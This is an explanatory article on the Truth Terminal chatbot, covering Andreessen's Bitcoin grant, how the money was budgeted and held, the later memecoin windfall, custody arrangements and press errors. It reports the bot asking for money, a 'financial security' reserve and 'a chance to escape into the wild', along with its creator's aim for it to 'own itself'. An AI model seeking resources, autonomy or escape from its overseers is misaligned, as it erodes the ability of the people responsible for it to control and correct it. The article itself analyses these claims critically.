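The full logs of 8 and 9 July would show the text the model was given before each reply and what Ayrey had typed. They might show whether the word "mandate" came from the model or from one of his prompts. The rejected candidates would show how unusual the published replies were. If 18 of 20 candidates included both the refusal of a sale and the request for a mandate, the published refusal was typical of the model's output, but if only one did, the refusal was largely Ayrey's choice.

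Repeated runs would be better still, because they would not depend on how many candidates Ayrey happened to generate. A researcher would need Ayrey's fine-tuned Llama model as it was in early July, its settings and the exact text that came before each reply. They could then generate 1,000 answers to Andreessen's messages and count the requests for money. If the true rate were 5 percent, the estimate would normally fall within about 1.4 percentage points of it. Further runs could leave out the $5 million plan, or replace Andreessen with an unknown user, to measure how much each affected the result.

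Only fragments of this evidence are public. Infinite Backrooms hosts some of Truth Terminal's conversations, including the one that Ettinger quotes, and the LessWrong post links to a log there. These logs show what the model wrote in those sessions, but they don't include the rejected candidates for its replies to Andreessen. According to The Defiant, Ayrey said in October 2024 that he would not sell any GOAT until he had released a research paper, a roadmap and an artist's statement. None of the press coverage of the grant, up to Walker's article a year later, mentions anyone releasing the rejected candidates or any outsider repeating the July exchange with the original model.

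According to the LessWrong post, Truth Terminal talked at length with other chatbots on a Discord server before it joined X. Members of that server may have kept the conversations, which could show whether the model was already talking about money before Ayrey asked what it would do with $5 million.

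## What the money was for and how it was spent

Truth Terminal gave Andreessen a short budget before he paid, but nobody had to follow it. Andreessen and Ayrey have described only one purchase in detail, a $1,000 payment to Ayrey for a tool that let the bot make pictures. The project later held cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars, but most of that came from memecoins that strangers sent it, not from investing the grant.

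### The budget

When Andreessen asked what it needed, the bot listed "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", according to International Business Times. Ettinger reported that the bot requested the stipend for Ayrey in the same answer. The two priced items total $30,000 to $45,000, which left $5,000 to $20,000 of the $50,000 grant for the hardware and any stipend.

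That could have bought a modest machine. Large language models usually run on GPUs rather than on a CPU, the general-purpose processor in any computer, and the main constraint is memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 35 gigabytes, which fits on two high-end gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Those cards had a list price of about $1,600 each in 2024. The uncompressed model would have required at least two data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each, which would probably have cost more than $20,000.

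"AI tunings" presumably meant more fine-tuning, and the bot's figure was generous if it covered only computing. Ayrey estimated his training data at about 500 megabytes. By a standard rule of thumb, one pass through that much text with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 50 to 100 hours on a single data-centre GPU, which would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to rent in 2024. The money would have paid for dozens of such runs, or for a lot of a programmer's time.

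The largest item in the budget was a reserve of $20,000 to $30,000, which the bot said it wanted for "financial security" in case something impaired its ability to make money. This was 40 to 60 percent of the eventual grant, so leaving half the money unspent would have been consistent with the budget.

The bot also wrote that it was willing to negotiate on every point, according to a transcription of the thread in Moneycessity's *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever*, an investment newsletter. Without haggling, Andreessen offered a "one-time grant" $5,000 above the top of the two priced ranges.

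Andreessen later said the grant had no strings attached, although calling the terms "acceptable" may sound like agreeing to a contract. In ChainCatcher's text of the podcast, he recalls telling the bot that the money was a research grant for its various experiments, which could cover almost anything. None of the posts that reporters quoted required receipts or a report. The budget gave Andreessen a reason to pay, but it did not limit what Ayrey could do with the money.

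### Other plans, before and after the payment

Before Andreessen paid, the bot had also announced plans for its own token, meant for people who had engaged with it enough. It didn't say how much this would cost, but the plan may not have needed much of the grant. On the podcast, Andreessen described websites where anyone can create a coin with a few clicks.

The budget contained nothing for promoting the bot's religion, the "Goatse Gospel", and Andreessen has not given that as his reason for the grant, although the LessWrong post opens by saying that it was. The bot had posted about Goatse by the time he donated the money.

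It is less clear when the bot first proposed a Discord server and paid human helpers. Know Your Meme listed this plan on 10 July among the uses for the money, along with computing costs and upgrades, so the bot had posted it by the day after the payment. In his 2025 article, Walker summarises the bot's request as hardware, extra technical support and a stipend. The technical support could be either the "AI tunings" or the human helpers. Walker adds that the bot said it would use the grant to start its own money-making operation and secure "a chance to escape into the wild".

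Some of Truth Terminal's best-known ideas came after the payment. When Know Your Meme asked about its plans, the bot said it would make Ayrey sing silly songs about Goatse and then campaign to elect him prime minister of New Zealand. It put the chances of this at more than 50 percent.

Index.vn, a Vietnamese financial news site, reports that the bot first reacted to the grant by asking about a luxury yacht. When Ayrey explained that $50,000 was not enough, the bot asked whether any yacht cost less. The article is not very reliable on details, though the anecdote suits the persona. It quotes Andreessen as saying "Your terms are accepted", where the newsletter's transcription has "acceptable", which suggests that someone translated his words into Vietnamese and back. It also gives a value for the bot's wallet in April 2024, two months before the account's first post.

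The same article says the bot asked for $1 million to produce a film about the "Goatse Singularity", and for money to "buy" Andreessen. The film alone would have cost 20 times the grant, so the request must date from after the memecoin gifts arrived. The bot had already listed "weird movies" among its goals, along with forests and an "existential hope lab", in the Infinite Backrooms conversation that Ettinger quotes, which probably dates from July. It planned to pay for them by raising $5 million from a token launch. It described the grant only as money "to scale up", and put "recursive self improvement" (an AI repeatedly making itself more capable) and more computing power at the top of its list. Those two goals are close to the processor and the tunings in the budget.

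### The image tool

The only detailed account of a purchase is Andreessen's, from the October 2024 podcast. According to ChainCatcher, he said the bot started negotiating with Ayrey as soon as the money arrived. He said it was obsessed with memes but could produce only text, so it paid Ayrey $1,000 to connect it to an image generator and then began posting pictures. At the time of the podcast, he said, it was fantasising about what to do with the remaining $49,000.

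With such a tool, the language model writes a description of a picture, and a program sends it to a separate image model, such as DALL-E or Stable Diffusion. The program returns the picture for the account to post. Andreessen said the tool became part of the bot's "exocortex", an imaginary external brain that the model had written about and that Ayrey then began to build as software.

Andreessen also said the bot wanted to make money from the pictures by selling NFTs, unique digital tokens that usually represent ownership of an image or other item. But it had no software for creating NFTs or coins, and its only wallet was for Bitcoin.

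The story has some support, because the account could post pictures by the autumn. The help message in the prompt for the dream post of 20 October included an option to attach a picture, and Ayrey said he had deleted two posts that contained images. Andreessen is the only source for the price, the bargaining and the date of the purchase, which he presumably heard about from Ayrey or read about in the bot's posts.

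This also may not have been a payment in the usual sense. Ayrey wrote in a post quoted by the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki that he managed the bot's wallet. He also ran the model and approved its posts. If he took $1,000 for his work, he transferred it to himself from a fund he controlled. If he kept no separate accounts, he would only have reclassified the money as his own.

A buyer can normally refuse a bad price or go to another supplier. The bot could write that $1,000 was too much, but Ayrey could generate another answer, and the bot could not hire a different programmer without his help. It also could not be relied on to protect its funds. Pirate Wires reported that by 2025 it was repeatedly offering to give Ayrey all its memecoin money.

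A similar conflict of interest arises when a trustee, who manages property for someone else, sells his own services to the trust. Courts generally require such a sale to have permission in the trust document, informed consent from the beneficiaries or approval by a judge. Ayrey himself called the bot's later wealth the "trust fund of a child star", according to Index.vn. In July 2024, however, the bot had no legal trust, and no independent person is known to have reviewed the price.

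None of this makes the purchase improper. Andreessen had attached no conditions and accepted that the money was effectively going to Ayrey, and the bot's public output had included a request for a stipend for Ayrey. At $100 an hour, $1,000 would pay for ten hours of programming, a reasonable amount for building and testing such a tool. The payment can also be seen as part of the art project, in which Ayrey treated the model's text as a client's instructions and carried them out, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI had hired a person.

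### Where the rest went

Coverage from July 2024 to Walker's October 2025 article mentions only one other purchase from the grant, a purchase of GOAT that is itself doubtful, and neither Ayrey nor Andreessen seems to have published any accounts. It is therefore unclear whether the grant ever funded the bot's own processor, extra fine-tuning or paid helpers. Ayrey later hired a team, but by then he had other funding. Walker reports that two venture capital firms and an independent investor were backing his research lab, Upward Spiral.

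Most of the grant may still have been unspent in October 2024. Andreessen gave a figure of $49,000, and Ayrey told Walker that his security needs changed when he went "from being worth like $50,000" to a couple of million or more. But the $49,000 and $50,000 figures are round, and neither man was giving an account of the balance.

Ettinger found that whoever controlled the Bitcoin wallet had moved most of the money through a series of other wallets by mid-October. This does not show that anyone spent it, because a payment to a supplier can look the same on the Bitcoin ledger as a transfer to another address with the same owner. Ayrey may have been moving the coins somewhere safer, selling them for dollars or paying bills.

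The newsletter The Donut (2024) says the bot used the grant to buy $20,000 worth of GOAT. This is probably wrong, because it conflicts with Andreessen's statement, made after the coin had taken off, that $49,000 remained. Buying GOAT would also have required exchanging Bitcoin for a currency on the Solana network. The exchange is easy, but the purchase would appear on Solana's public ledger, and none of the other coverage mentions one. The claim may come from mistaking a gift of GOAT for a purchase.

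### The Bitcoin and its later value

Andreessen sent exactly 0.86643115 bitcoin, according to Ettinger. For this to equal $50,000, one bitcoin must have cost

$50,000 / 0.86643115 ≈ $57,708.

CoinDesk (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, reported a Bitcoin price of around $57,400 on the European morning of 9 July. The price implied by the grant is only half a percent higher, a normal movement over the hours before Andreessen paid that evening. He evidently chose a round sum in dollars and converted it at the market rate.

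According to Moneycessity, before the payment Ayrey publicly confirmed the bot's Bitcoin address but admitted that he had corrected it by trimming the word "reflections" from the end. The mistake would probably not have cost Andreessen anything, because Bitcoin addresses contain a built-in check against typing errors and wallet software normally blocks payments to invalid ones.

If Ayrey had simply kept the coins, their value would have more than doubled and then fallen below the original $50,000. Bitcoin reached its record price of $126,080 on 6 October 2025, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bitcoin Plunges Below $42,000*. At that price, the whole grant would have been worth about $109,240. On 5 December 2026, after a steep fall, EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026) gave a price of $43,230. The calculation is then

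0.86643115 × $43,230 ≈ $37,456,

which is 25 percent less than Andreessen paid. If Ayrey took the $1,000 for the image tool in Bitcoin soon after the grant, the remainder would be worth about $36,700.

Bitcoin was therefore a poor place to keep the "financial security" part of the budget. A reserve of $20,000 to $30,000 would have shrunk to between $15,000 and $22,500. The price fell by more than 10 percent in the 24 hours before the December reading, which would have taken about $4,500 off the full grant.

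### Why the fortune did not come from the grant

An anonymous account created the coin GOAT on 10 October 2024 and sent the bot a link to it. The bot endorsed the coin, traders rushed to buy it, and within about a month its total market value was more than $1 billion, according to Walker. By October 2025 it had fallen to around $80 million. Neither Ayrey nor Truth Terminal created the coin, as Protos pointed out when the story first spread.

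The bot's wealth grew because people sent it GOAT and then many other memecoins. Walker explains that memecoin investors often give large amounts of a coin to a public figure, hoping that person will promote it. The giver can profit from this. If a trader gives the bot half of his coins and its endorsement triples the price, the half he keeps is worth 50 percent more than his original holding. Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and donated tokens to its wallet.

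The wallet was worth just under $500,000 when Ettinger wrote about it in mid-October 2024. Walker says that in 2025 the wallet peaked at about $50 million and the AI's crypto holdings at more than $66 million. The larger figure may include other wallets, or the two figures may come from different estimates. Even at Bitcoin's record price, the full grant would have been worth only 0.2 percent of $50 million.

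Even if $20,000 of the grant went to buying GOAT, as The Donut reports, that would not explain the fortune either. Index.vn reports that GOAT made up only about $1.5 million of the roughly $40 million in the wallet, which also held dozens of other donated memecoins. The article dates these figures to April 2024, before GOAT existed, and probably means April 2025. If the figures are right, GOAT was less than 4 percent of the total.

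These totals also overstate how much money Ayrey could have raised by selling. They multiply the number of coins by the latest price, but a large sale pushes the price down. Many memecoins trade through automated pools that hold both the coin and a more established currency, and set the price by the ratio between them. Suppose a pool contains 10 million coins and $1 million, so one coin costs 10 cents. A wallet with another 10 million coins appears to hold $1 million. Under the most common pricing rule, the number of coins in the pool multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same, ignoring fees. If the owner sells everything, the pool ends up with 20 million coins and $500,000, and the owner receives only $500,000.

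The grant may still have contributed to the fortune through publicity. The Information describes someone creating GOAT as Andreessen's posts drew attention to the bot, and the account's following grew about sevenfold between the payment and mid-October. But the account posted constantly during the three months between the grant and the coin. It is impossible to tell how much of its audience came from Andreessen's money and how much came from his posts or the bot's own jokes.

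## Who held the money

Ayrey most likely held the private key to the Bitcoin that Andreessen sent and was most plausibly its legal owner. By December 2024 he reportedly needed a council's approval to spend the bot's money, and in January 2025 he announced a foundation to manage it. These arrangements mainly concerned the bot's much larger memecoin holdings, and it is unclear whether they ever covered the Bitcoin from Andreessen.

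### Four kinds of control

The owner of an ordinary bank account usually decides what to pay and knows the password. With cryptocurrency, different people can easily own the money, decide on payments and hold the private key. Whoever holds the key can make a payment, even a thief who copied it. Someone without the key can only propose a payment to the holder. Anyone whose consent is needed to make a payment can block it. Legal ownership determines who is entitled to the money and who can sue if it disappears, but the Bitcoin network does not check it. A person can also own money without being able to spend it, as when only a parent can withdraw a child's savings.

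Truth Terminal could always propose payments in text, but its proposals had no effect unless the key holder acted on them. These included its repeated offers to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, which Pirate Wires' *the first ai meme god* mentions.

### The Bitcoin wallet in July 2024

Andreessen's account gives the bot the largest role. In ChainCatcher's text of the podcast, he says that Ayrey set up the Bitcoin wallet that the model had imagined and "granted access" to it. The LessWrong post says, without giving a source, that the money went to "Andy's crypto-wallet". Both descriptions could be true, since Ayrey could have opened a wallet for the bot, given the model the address and kept the private key.

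The model cannot have created the wallet just by writing text. An address it made up would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing Bitcoin's check for typing errors, and even then nobody would have the matching key. Ettinger found that most of the Bitcoin later moved to other wallets, so somebody had the key. That person, or someone working with them, must have created the address with wallet software and then put it in the model's prompt or pasted it into the post. Ayrey is the obvious candidate. He ran the model, approved its posts, and knew the right address, since he publicly corrected it before Andreessen paid.

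Andreessen's use of "access" is harder to interpret. A program with only the address can look up the balance but cannot spend anything. Ayrey could also have let the model write payment requests for him to approve and sign. With full access, software would hold the private key and sign a payment whenever the model wrote the right command.

Truth Terminal probably didn't have full access to the money. Giving it that access would have been reckless, because the model read replies from strangers and at least one of them tried to talk it into handing over the grant. In a post from 21 October 2024, quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, Ayrey described a strong pull towards "giving TT the ability to transact on the blockchain". He may have been thinking mainly of memecoins, but he is unlikely to have written this if the bot had been spending Bitcoin by itself since July. If any Bitcoin was spent on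 the image tool, Ayrey probably made that transfer too.

International Business Times reported that after the payment, Conor Grogan, a director at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered to help the bot generate a wallet securely. It did not report whether Ayrey accepted. A private key should be random, and a language model is a bad source for one because it tends to produce likely text, which a thief might guess. Even a random key is at risk if its owner types it into a prompt or keeps it on a computer that hackers can reach. Grogan's offer is not evidence that the existing wallet had either problem.

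In the July statements reporters quoted, Ayrey confirmed the grant and explained how he filtered the bot's posts, but did not say who held the key. He addressed that publicly in October, when the bot's holdings had become valuable and traders were asking questions.

### The legal recipient of the grant

Only people and legally recognised bodies, such as companies, can own property, so Truth Terminal, as software, could not own the grant. No company is known to have been behind Truth Terminal in July 2024, which makes Ayrey the most plausible recipient. Andreessen's remark that he was in effect paying Ayrey supports this.

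Protos also treated Ayrey as the owner in October 2024, and argued that he therefore had legal duties, including truthful advertising and compliance with sanctions rules. The article describes these duties in terms of American law and oddly calls him the owner of "US assets", although he lives in New Zealand and Bitcoin has no obvious location. Its basic point that a person was accountable for the money is sound.

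Ayrey probably did not hold the money on trust for the bot. In New Zealand, as in other countries with English-style law, a private trust normally needs a beneficiary who can enforce it in court, and software cannot sue. Courts do sometimes order a recipient to return money given or lent for one specific purpose if that purpose fails. Andreessen's claim of this kind would have been weak because he had attached no conditions, so he probably could not have recovered the money even if Ayrey had spent it all on himself.

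### A second wallet for memecoins

The bot's fortune went into a different wallet. An X user prompted the bot to create it on the Solana network in October 2024, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by Arkham, a company that analyses cryptocurrency ledgers. The article calls the bot an "active economic participant" but adds that it relied on "human intermediaries" to create the wallet. By 15 October the wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth some $635,000, and about $21,000 in other coins.

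Ayrey wrote on 21 October that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, "trust or similar", that would meet the bot's needs. He promised not to adjust the bot's token holdings until there was a transparent process for governing them. He evidently meant the memecoins, and the reported text of his statement does not mention the Bitcoin. Bitcoin and Solana have separate ledgers, so a statement about one wallet may not apply to the other.

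Ayrey also had coins of his own. In ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he says that other people had given him 1.25 million GOAT and that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. He says he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked and thought trading would be unfair. IQ.wiki values the bot's 1.93 million GOAT at more than $832,000. At the same price, Ayrey's 1.25 million would have been worth roughly $540,000.

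Ayrey publicly distinguished his own holdings from the bot's, which made it harder for him to treat the bot's coins as his own later. But he still controlled both, and could have moved the bot's tokens despite his promise to leave them alone. Nobody else was publicly known to have the power to stop him.

On 23 October, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, asked the bot whether it wanted its own wallet. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto* says the bot had expressed frustration over its lack of financial freedom, and that Ayrey managed its existing wallet.

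Armstrong's offer would not have made the bot independent. Someone would have had to connect the new wallet to the model, and whoever runs that connection can usually copy the key. Engineers can reduce that risk by locking the key inside a chip that the operator cannot read. But Ayrey would still have chosen what the model read, and he could have run the model repeatedly until it wrote a payment command he liked.

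### The takeover of Ayrey's X account

On 29 October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account while he was on holiday in Thailand. He told Walker that he woke to his chief technology officer and head of security banging on his hotel room door. They found that the crypto wallets and the bot's X account were safe. The hackers were using Ayrey's account to promote their own memecoin, and he needed three days to regain access.

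According to Ayrey, the attacker used fake documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his website's domain name. Someone who controls a domain can often read email sent to its addresses, including password resets. That may be how the attacker got into the X account, and it would also explain why the attacker didn't get into the wallets. No company can reset the private key of an ordinary Bitcoin or Solana wallet by email, so a thief needs the key itself.

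Some people suspected that Ayrey had staged the attack to profit from the new coin. Walker reports that a respected independent cryptocurrency investigator supported Ayrey's account and linked the attack to a larger hacking operation. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the culprit was in Australia and was gambling the money away at online casinos. The claim that the wallets were safe comes from Ayrey, but lying about it would have been risky, because anyone who knew their addresses could have seen a large theft on the public ledger.

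Keeping the key secure could not protect donations that had yet to arrive, because donors learned the bot's address from X. A hacker who controlled its account could have posted a different address. If that had happened on 9 July, Andreessen might have sent $50,000 to a thief. Ayrey's public confirmation of the address offered some protection, but only while he controlled his own account.

After the attack, Ayrey and his team moved the bot's assets to a more secure wallet. Walker does not say what kind of wallet it was or whether the move included the remaining Bitcoin.

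### The Truth Terminal council

According to a reworded copy of a December 2024 TechCrunch report, Ayrey by then had no direct access to the money, and any withdrawal needed approval from both him and a group called the Truth Terminal council.

Such a rule can be a simple promise, or a multi-signature wallet can enforce it by paying out only when a set number of separate key holders approve. In a 2-of-3 wallet, for example, three people hold one key each. Any two of them can make a payment, and the network rejects a payment that only one has signed.

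A 2-of-3 wallet would not have produced the rule that TechCrunch described. If Ayrey had held one key and two council members had held the others, the council could have paid without him. Suppose more generally that a wallet has *n* keys and requires *m* signatures, and that Ayrey holds *k* of the keys. He cannot pay alone if *k* is less than *m*. The others cannot pay without him if their *n* − *k* keys are fewer than *m*. Both conditions are true only if

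*n* − *m* < *k* < *m*.

A 2-of-2 wallet, with one key for Ayrey and one for the council, meets this requirement, but losing either key would freeze the money permanently. A wallet with four keys that requires three signatures is safer. If Ayrey held two keys and two council members held one each, every payment would require Ayrey and at least one council member, and they could still make payments if any one key were lost.

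If such a rule was enforced, Ayrey could block any payment but could not make one alone, and neither could a thief who stole all his keys. Nothing in the report suggests that the bot had a key or a vote.

The council's ability to restrain Ayrey would have depended on who its members were. None of the reports names them or says who chose them. If they were his employees, or if he could replace them at will, the council would have protected the money much better from thieves than from Ayrey. The reports also don't say whether the wallet required several signatures, so the rule may have depended on his good faith.

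It is doubtful that the rule covered Andreessen's Bitcoin. The article describes a dedicated wallet for the grant, then the council's approval, then a balance of about $37.5 million, as if there were only one wallet. But the grant was far too small to account for much of that balance, which must have been mostly memecoins. The Bitcoin that left its original address may or may not have come under the council's control.

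The article also says that Ayrey had no control over the money from memecoins, although he had written in October that he managed the wallet. He may have given up sole control in between, perhaps when his team moved the assets after the attack. The article must mean that he lacked sole control, because he helped arrange a large sale of memecoins the following month.

### The foundation and the Truth Collective

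In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the bot's intellectual property and wallet assets, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). The foundation was a short-term solution, and he ultimately wanted the bot to become an autonomous entity. He said the foundation had enough capital to hire a team, give grants and buy equipment such as GPUs. If the bot entered into a contract, the foundation would presumably be the legal party to it, and the human custodians whom Pirate Wires mentions would sign.

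The announcement also describes how people made one large decision about the bot's money. In early January, Ayrey and a "financial committee" discussed how to manage the bot's holdings without disrupting the market. They accepted an anonymous offer to buy some of its Fartcoin, a memecoin inspired by the bot's posts, and completed the private sale on 21 January. The buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the price. Part of the proceeds went towards buying more GOAT for the bot.

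The sale involved 15 million Fartcoin, according to *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025). They were worth about $21.8 million at the article's 23 January market price of $1.45. A private buyer would probably have demanded a discount for such a large quantity, but neither article gives the actual sale price or mentions whether anyone consulted the bot.

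It is debatable whether Ayrey kept his October promise to leave the bot's tokens alone until a transparent process existed. He consulted a committee and disclosed the sale within about two days, but the announcement as reported did not name the committee's members, and the public heard about the decision only after it was final. Ayrey also listed a "sustainable council structure" as something still to build, so the council that TechCrunch described in December was probably provisional. The financial committee may have been part of that council or the same group under another name.

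Tax was another reason to create a legal entity. Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey a huge tax bill based on the assets' paper value. The lawyers evidently feared that the tax authorities would treat the coins as his. If New Zealand had taxed the whole $43 million portfolio as his income at its top rate of 39 percent, he would have owed nearly $17 million. He might have struggled to raise that much by selling thinly traded coins.

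Walker calls the organisation the Truth Collective and says that Ayrey set it up in early 2025. It is probably the foundation from the January announcement under another name. Walker writes that it "will be" a non-profit that owns the bot's wallets, intellectual property and related digital assets until AIs are allowed to own property themselves. He was writing nine months after the announcement, so the future tense suggests that Ayrey had not yet finished setting up the non-profit or transferring the assets. Walker does not say where Ayrey registered it or who runs it. Its legal status in 2026 is unclear. The word "foundation" does not settle this, because in some countries it refers to a specific kind of legal body and in others a trust or company can simply use it as a name.

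Investors had put $500,000 into Ayrey's lab, Upward Spiral, by December 2024, according to TechCrunch. If the foundation paid the lab to work on the bot, Ayrey could be on both sides of the deal, as he was with the image tool. A council with independent members would be most useful in that situation.

The bot could still make suggestions. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin* says Ayrey discussed spending proposals with it and would consider reasonable requests. The table shows who most likely had each power. Its July 2024 entries concern Andreessen's Bitcoin, and most of the later ones concern the memecoins.

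| Power | July 2024 | October to December 2024 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the private keys | Ayrey, most likely (LessWrong post) | Ayrey in October (ChainCatcher); not known for December | Not known |
| Proposing a payment | Truth Terminal and Ayrey (ChainCatcher) | Truth Terminal, through its stated goals, and Ayrey (TechCrunch) | Truth Terminal (Index.vn); Ayrey and the financial committee (ChainCatcher) |
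| Blocking a payment | Ayrey, most likely (LessWrong post) | Ayrey; also the council by December (TechCrunch) | Ayrey (Index.vn); the committee's power is not known |
| Owning the funds in law | Ayrey, most plausibly (Protos) | Ayrey, most plausibly (Protos) | The Truth Collective is the planned owner (Walker); completion of the transfer is not known |

### What it would take for the bot to own itself

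In a post that Walker quotes, Ayrey wrote that his long-term goal is for the bot to "own itself" as an independent entity. The law would first have to recognise it as a legal person. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians who act on its behalf.

A similar law for AI could make Truth Terminal the owner of its wallets, but it would not put the bot in charge of them. Guardians would have to sign its payments, or someone would have to connect the model to the keys. If Ayrey still chose among the model's outputs, he would also choose which payments it made.

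## How the press told the story

In July 2024, reporters treated the grant as a curious story about Marc Andreessen. After the GOAT token took off in October, articles presented the grant as the start of a story about an AI that had made itself rich. Many of these articles credited Truth Terminal with things other people had done, although the July coverage had described Ayrey's control over its posts.

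### July 2024: an odd gift

International Business Times covered the grant as a cryptocurrency story. Its headline began with "Permissionless Funding", a phrase that cryptocurrency enthusiasts on X had used to praise the grant, meaning that anyone can send Bitcoin without asking a bank. Ayrey had to approve each of the bot's posts, and the article quoted him on this filtering. But it described the money as going to the bot's wallet and did not discuss who could spend it.

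Aidan Walker's article for Know Your Meme called the bot "supposedly autonomous" in its first sentence and "autonomous" two paragraphs later. It reported that some people doubted the bot's independence and that Ayrey acknowledged curating its posts, but still called the fundraising "certainly a milestone in the development of artificial intelligence". Know Your Meme also interviewed the bot, which said it understood meme culture better than humans, or at least had "a better model of it". The interview didn't independently check Ayrey's account, since he presumably passed on the answers.

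The AI Daily Brief's podcast episode *Marc Andreessen gives a meme obsessed AI agent 50k in BTC* presented the grant as one of the wilder stories the show had covered and listed "emerging AI consciousness" among its themes. All three headlines describe Andreessen as giving the bot money.

### October 2024: an AI millionaire

The first articles about GOAT gave the bot a larger part. *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, which Squiffs wrote for The Defiant when the coin was worth about $19 million, describes the bot's account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". But its last paragraph mentions "initial operators" and quotes Ayrey saying that every one of the bot's "probability branches" was now promoting coins and that he would have to rethink how mentions worked. If Ayrey could change which messages the bot responded to, he was still operating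 it.

On Tuesday 15 October, a post by the X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes went viral. It said that Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 "to help it escape into the wild", and that the agent had "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Ettinger noted that the $150 million figure probably came from the value of all GOAT in existence. The bot's own wallet held less than $500,000.

The phrase "AI millionaire" caught on quickly. Blockworks wrote that the bot had made an "apparently independent choice" to endorse GOAT and was well on its way to becoming the first AI millionaire. The article left out the grant because it was about whether memecoins could help AI companies turn attention into revenue. By 29 October The Donut was calling Truth Terminal the first known "autonomous AI millionaire in history", though it mistook the obscene meme for one about goats. Know Your Meme's later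 encyclopedia entry also calls the bot the first AI agent millionaire, without the "supposedly" used in July.

Ettinger gives one reason the label seemed important. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had proposed a successor to the Turing test that would require a machine to make a million dollars rather than be mistaken for a human. Truth Terminal's jokes and endorsements did attract valuable gifts, but receiving gifts through an account that a person supervises is much easier than the task Suleyman had in mind.

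The Information's feature returns the focus to people, opening with Andreessen entering Ayrey's life and treating the money as support for Ayrey's project. But it also says that the bot promoted GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey. That is wrong about the formal endorsement, which came after Ayrey asked the bot about the coin.

### The claim that the bot launched GOAT

An anonymous person issued the memecoin GOAT for less than $2, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024). By 13 October, two days before the viral post, Ayrey had publicly denied that the bot launched the coin, so the false claim spread after he had corrected it.

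DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* traces much of the confusion to readers who misunderstood that post. "Spawned" was fair in the sense of "led to", since the bot's posts had inspired the coin, but it can also mean "produced", and X users were soon writing that the chatbot had "created its own crypto memecoin". AMBCrypto's *GOAT crypto* then described GOAT as the first memecoin "created independently by an AI agent". Even "first" was doubtful, because Squiffs had already mentioned Turbo, a coin from May 2023 for which the same claim was made.

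Some people acted on the false version. Arthur Hayes, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, said he "immediately aped in" (trader slang for buying in a hurry) when he heard that an AI had launched its own memecoin and religion. DL News' *The mysterious AI memecoin GOAT soars 57%* quoted him and corrected the claim in the next few lines.

A third article, DL News' *How bizarre AI cults are creating a new billion-dollar crypto memecoin bubble*, says GOAT became popular after the rumour spread. The rumour is probably only part of the explanation. The coin's market value had already risen from under $2 million to about $150 million before the viral post, largely because of a real endorsement. DL News reported that it doubled again by the end of that Tuesday, but going by the figures in Protos, it rose by about half. Some people who bought after the post may have understood the story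 and expected others to get excited about it.

Coverage often repeated an error alongside its correction. Toohey (2024), in *AI chatbots spawn shock meme cult, birth $258 million crypto empire*, an article for the culture blog Boing Boing, states clearly that the bot did not create GOAT, but the headline gives the opposite impression. The article, much of which summarises a YouTuber's account, also says wrongly that Ayrey gave an X account to one of the chatbots from his chat room. Truth Terminal was a separate model. On 29 October, blocmates' *Truth Terminal Creator Andy Ayrey on GOAT, AI Agents & Meme Coins* (2024) advertised an interview about "how AI launched a meme coin", although the interview's list of topics included the question of who had made GOAT.

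### The claim that the bot traded its way to a fortune

CoinGape's *Truth Terminal Becomes First AI Crypto Millionaire As GOAT Crosses $400M* reported that the bot "autonomously trades crypto" and had turned $50,000 into $1 million through "strategic" investments. CryptoRank's *"Truth Terminal" Turns $50k into $3.9M Trading Solana Memecoins* gave a larger sum, based on a value for 24 October. Both articles rest on the assumption that trading connected two real events, a grant in July and a valuable wallet in October.

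Evidence against this was already public. Ettinger had quoted an X user who pointed out that people were sending the bot memecoins for free and that the balance was not "trading profits from the original $50k". Ettinger also reported that, on the weekend before the viral post, Ayrey was still planning software to let the bot see its wallet balance, so the bot was unlikely to have been managing a portfolio.

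### The claim that the grant was meant for a coin or a religion

This error first appeared before GOAT existed. Know Your Meme reported in a July headline that Andreessen had given the bot the money "To Launch A Goatse Memecoin", although the article itself listed computing, upgrades and paid helpers. International Business Times described the grant as funding for the bot's projects, "including a token launch". The bot had announced a token, so these descriptions had some basis, but Andreessen had not asked it to launch one.

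In October, Toohey wrote that the bot had presented a "business plan" that included a memecoin, though Andreessen recalled no coherent plan. CoinDesk reported that traders were promoting GOAT as the first "VC-backed, AI-endorsed token", although no venture capitalist had backed it. The LessWrong post makes a similar claim, but says Andreessen paid to promote the bot's religion, the joke behind the coin, rather than the coin itself.

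Andreessen tried to correct the record on the day of the viral post. He said he had sent a "personal" research grant to the bot "and its creator @AndyAyrey" to support independent AI research, and that he had no role or financial interest in GOAT. The statement makes clear that he paid, rather than his firm. It also names Ayrey as a recipient, which most headlines about the grant left out.

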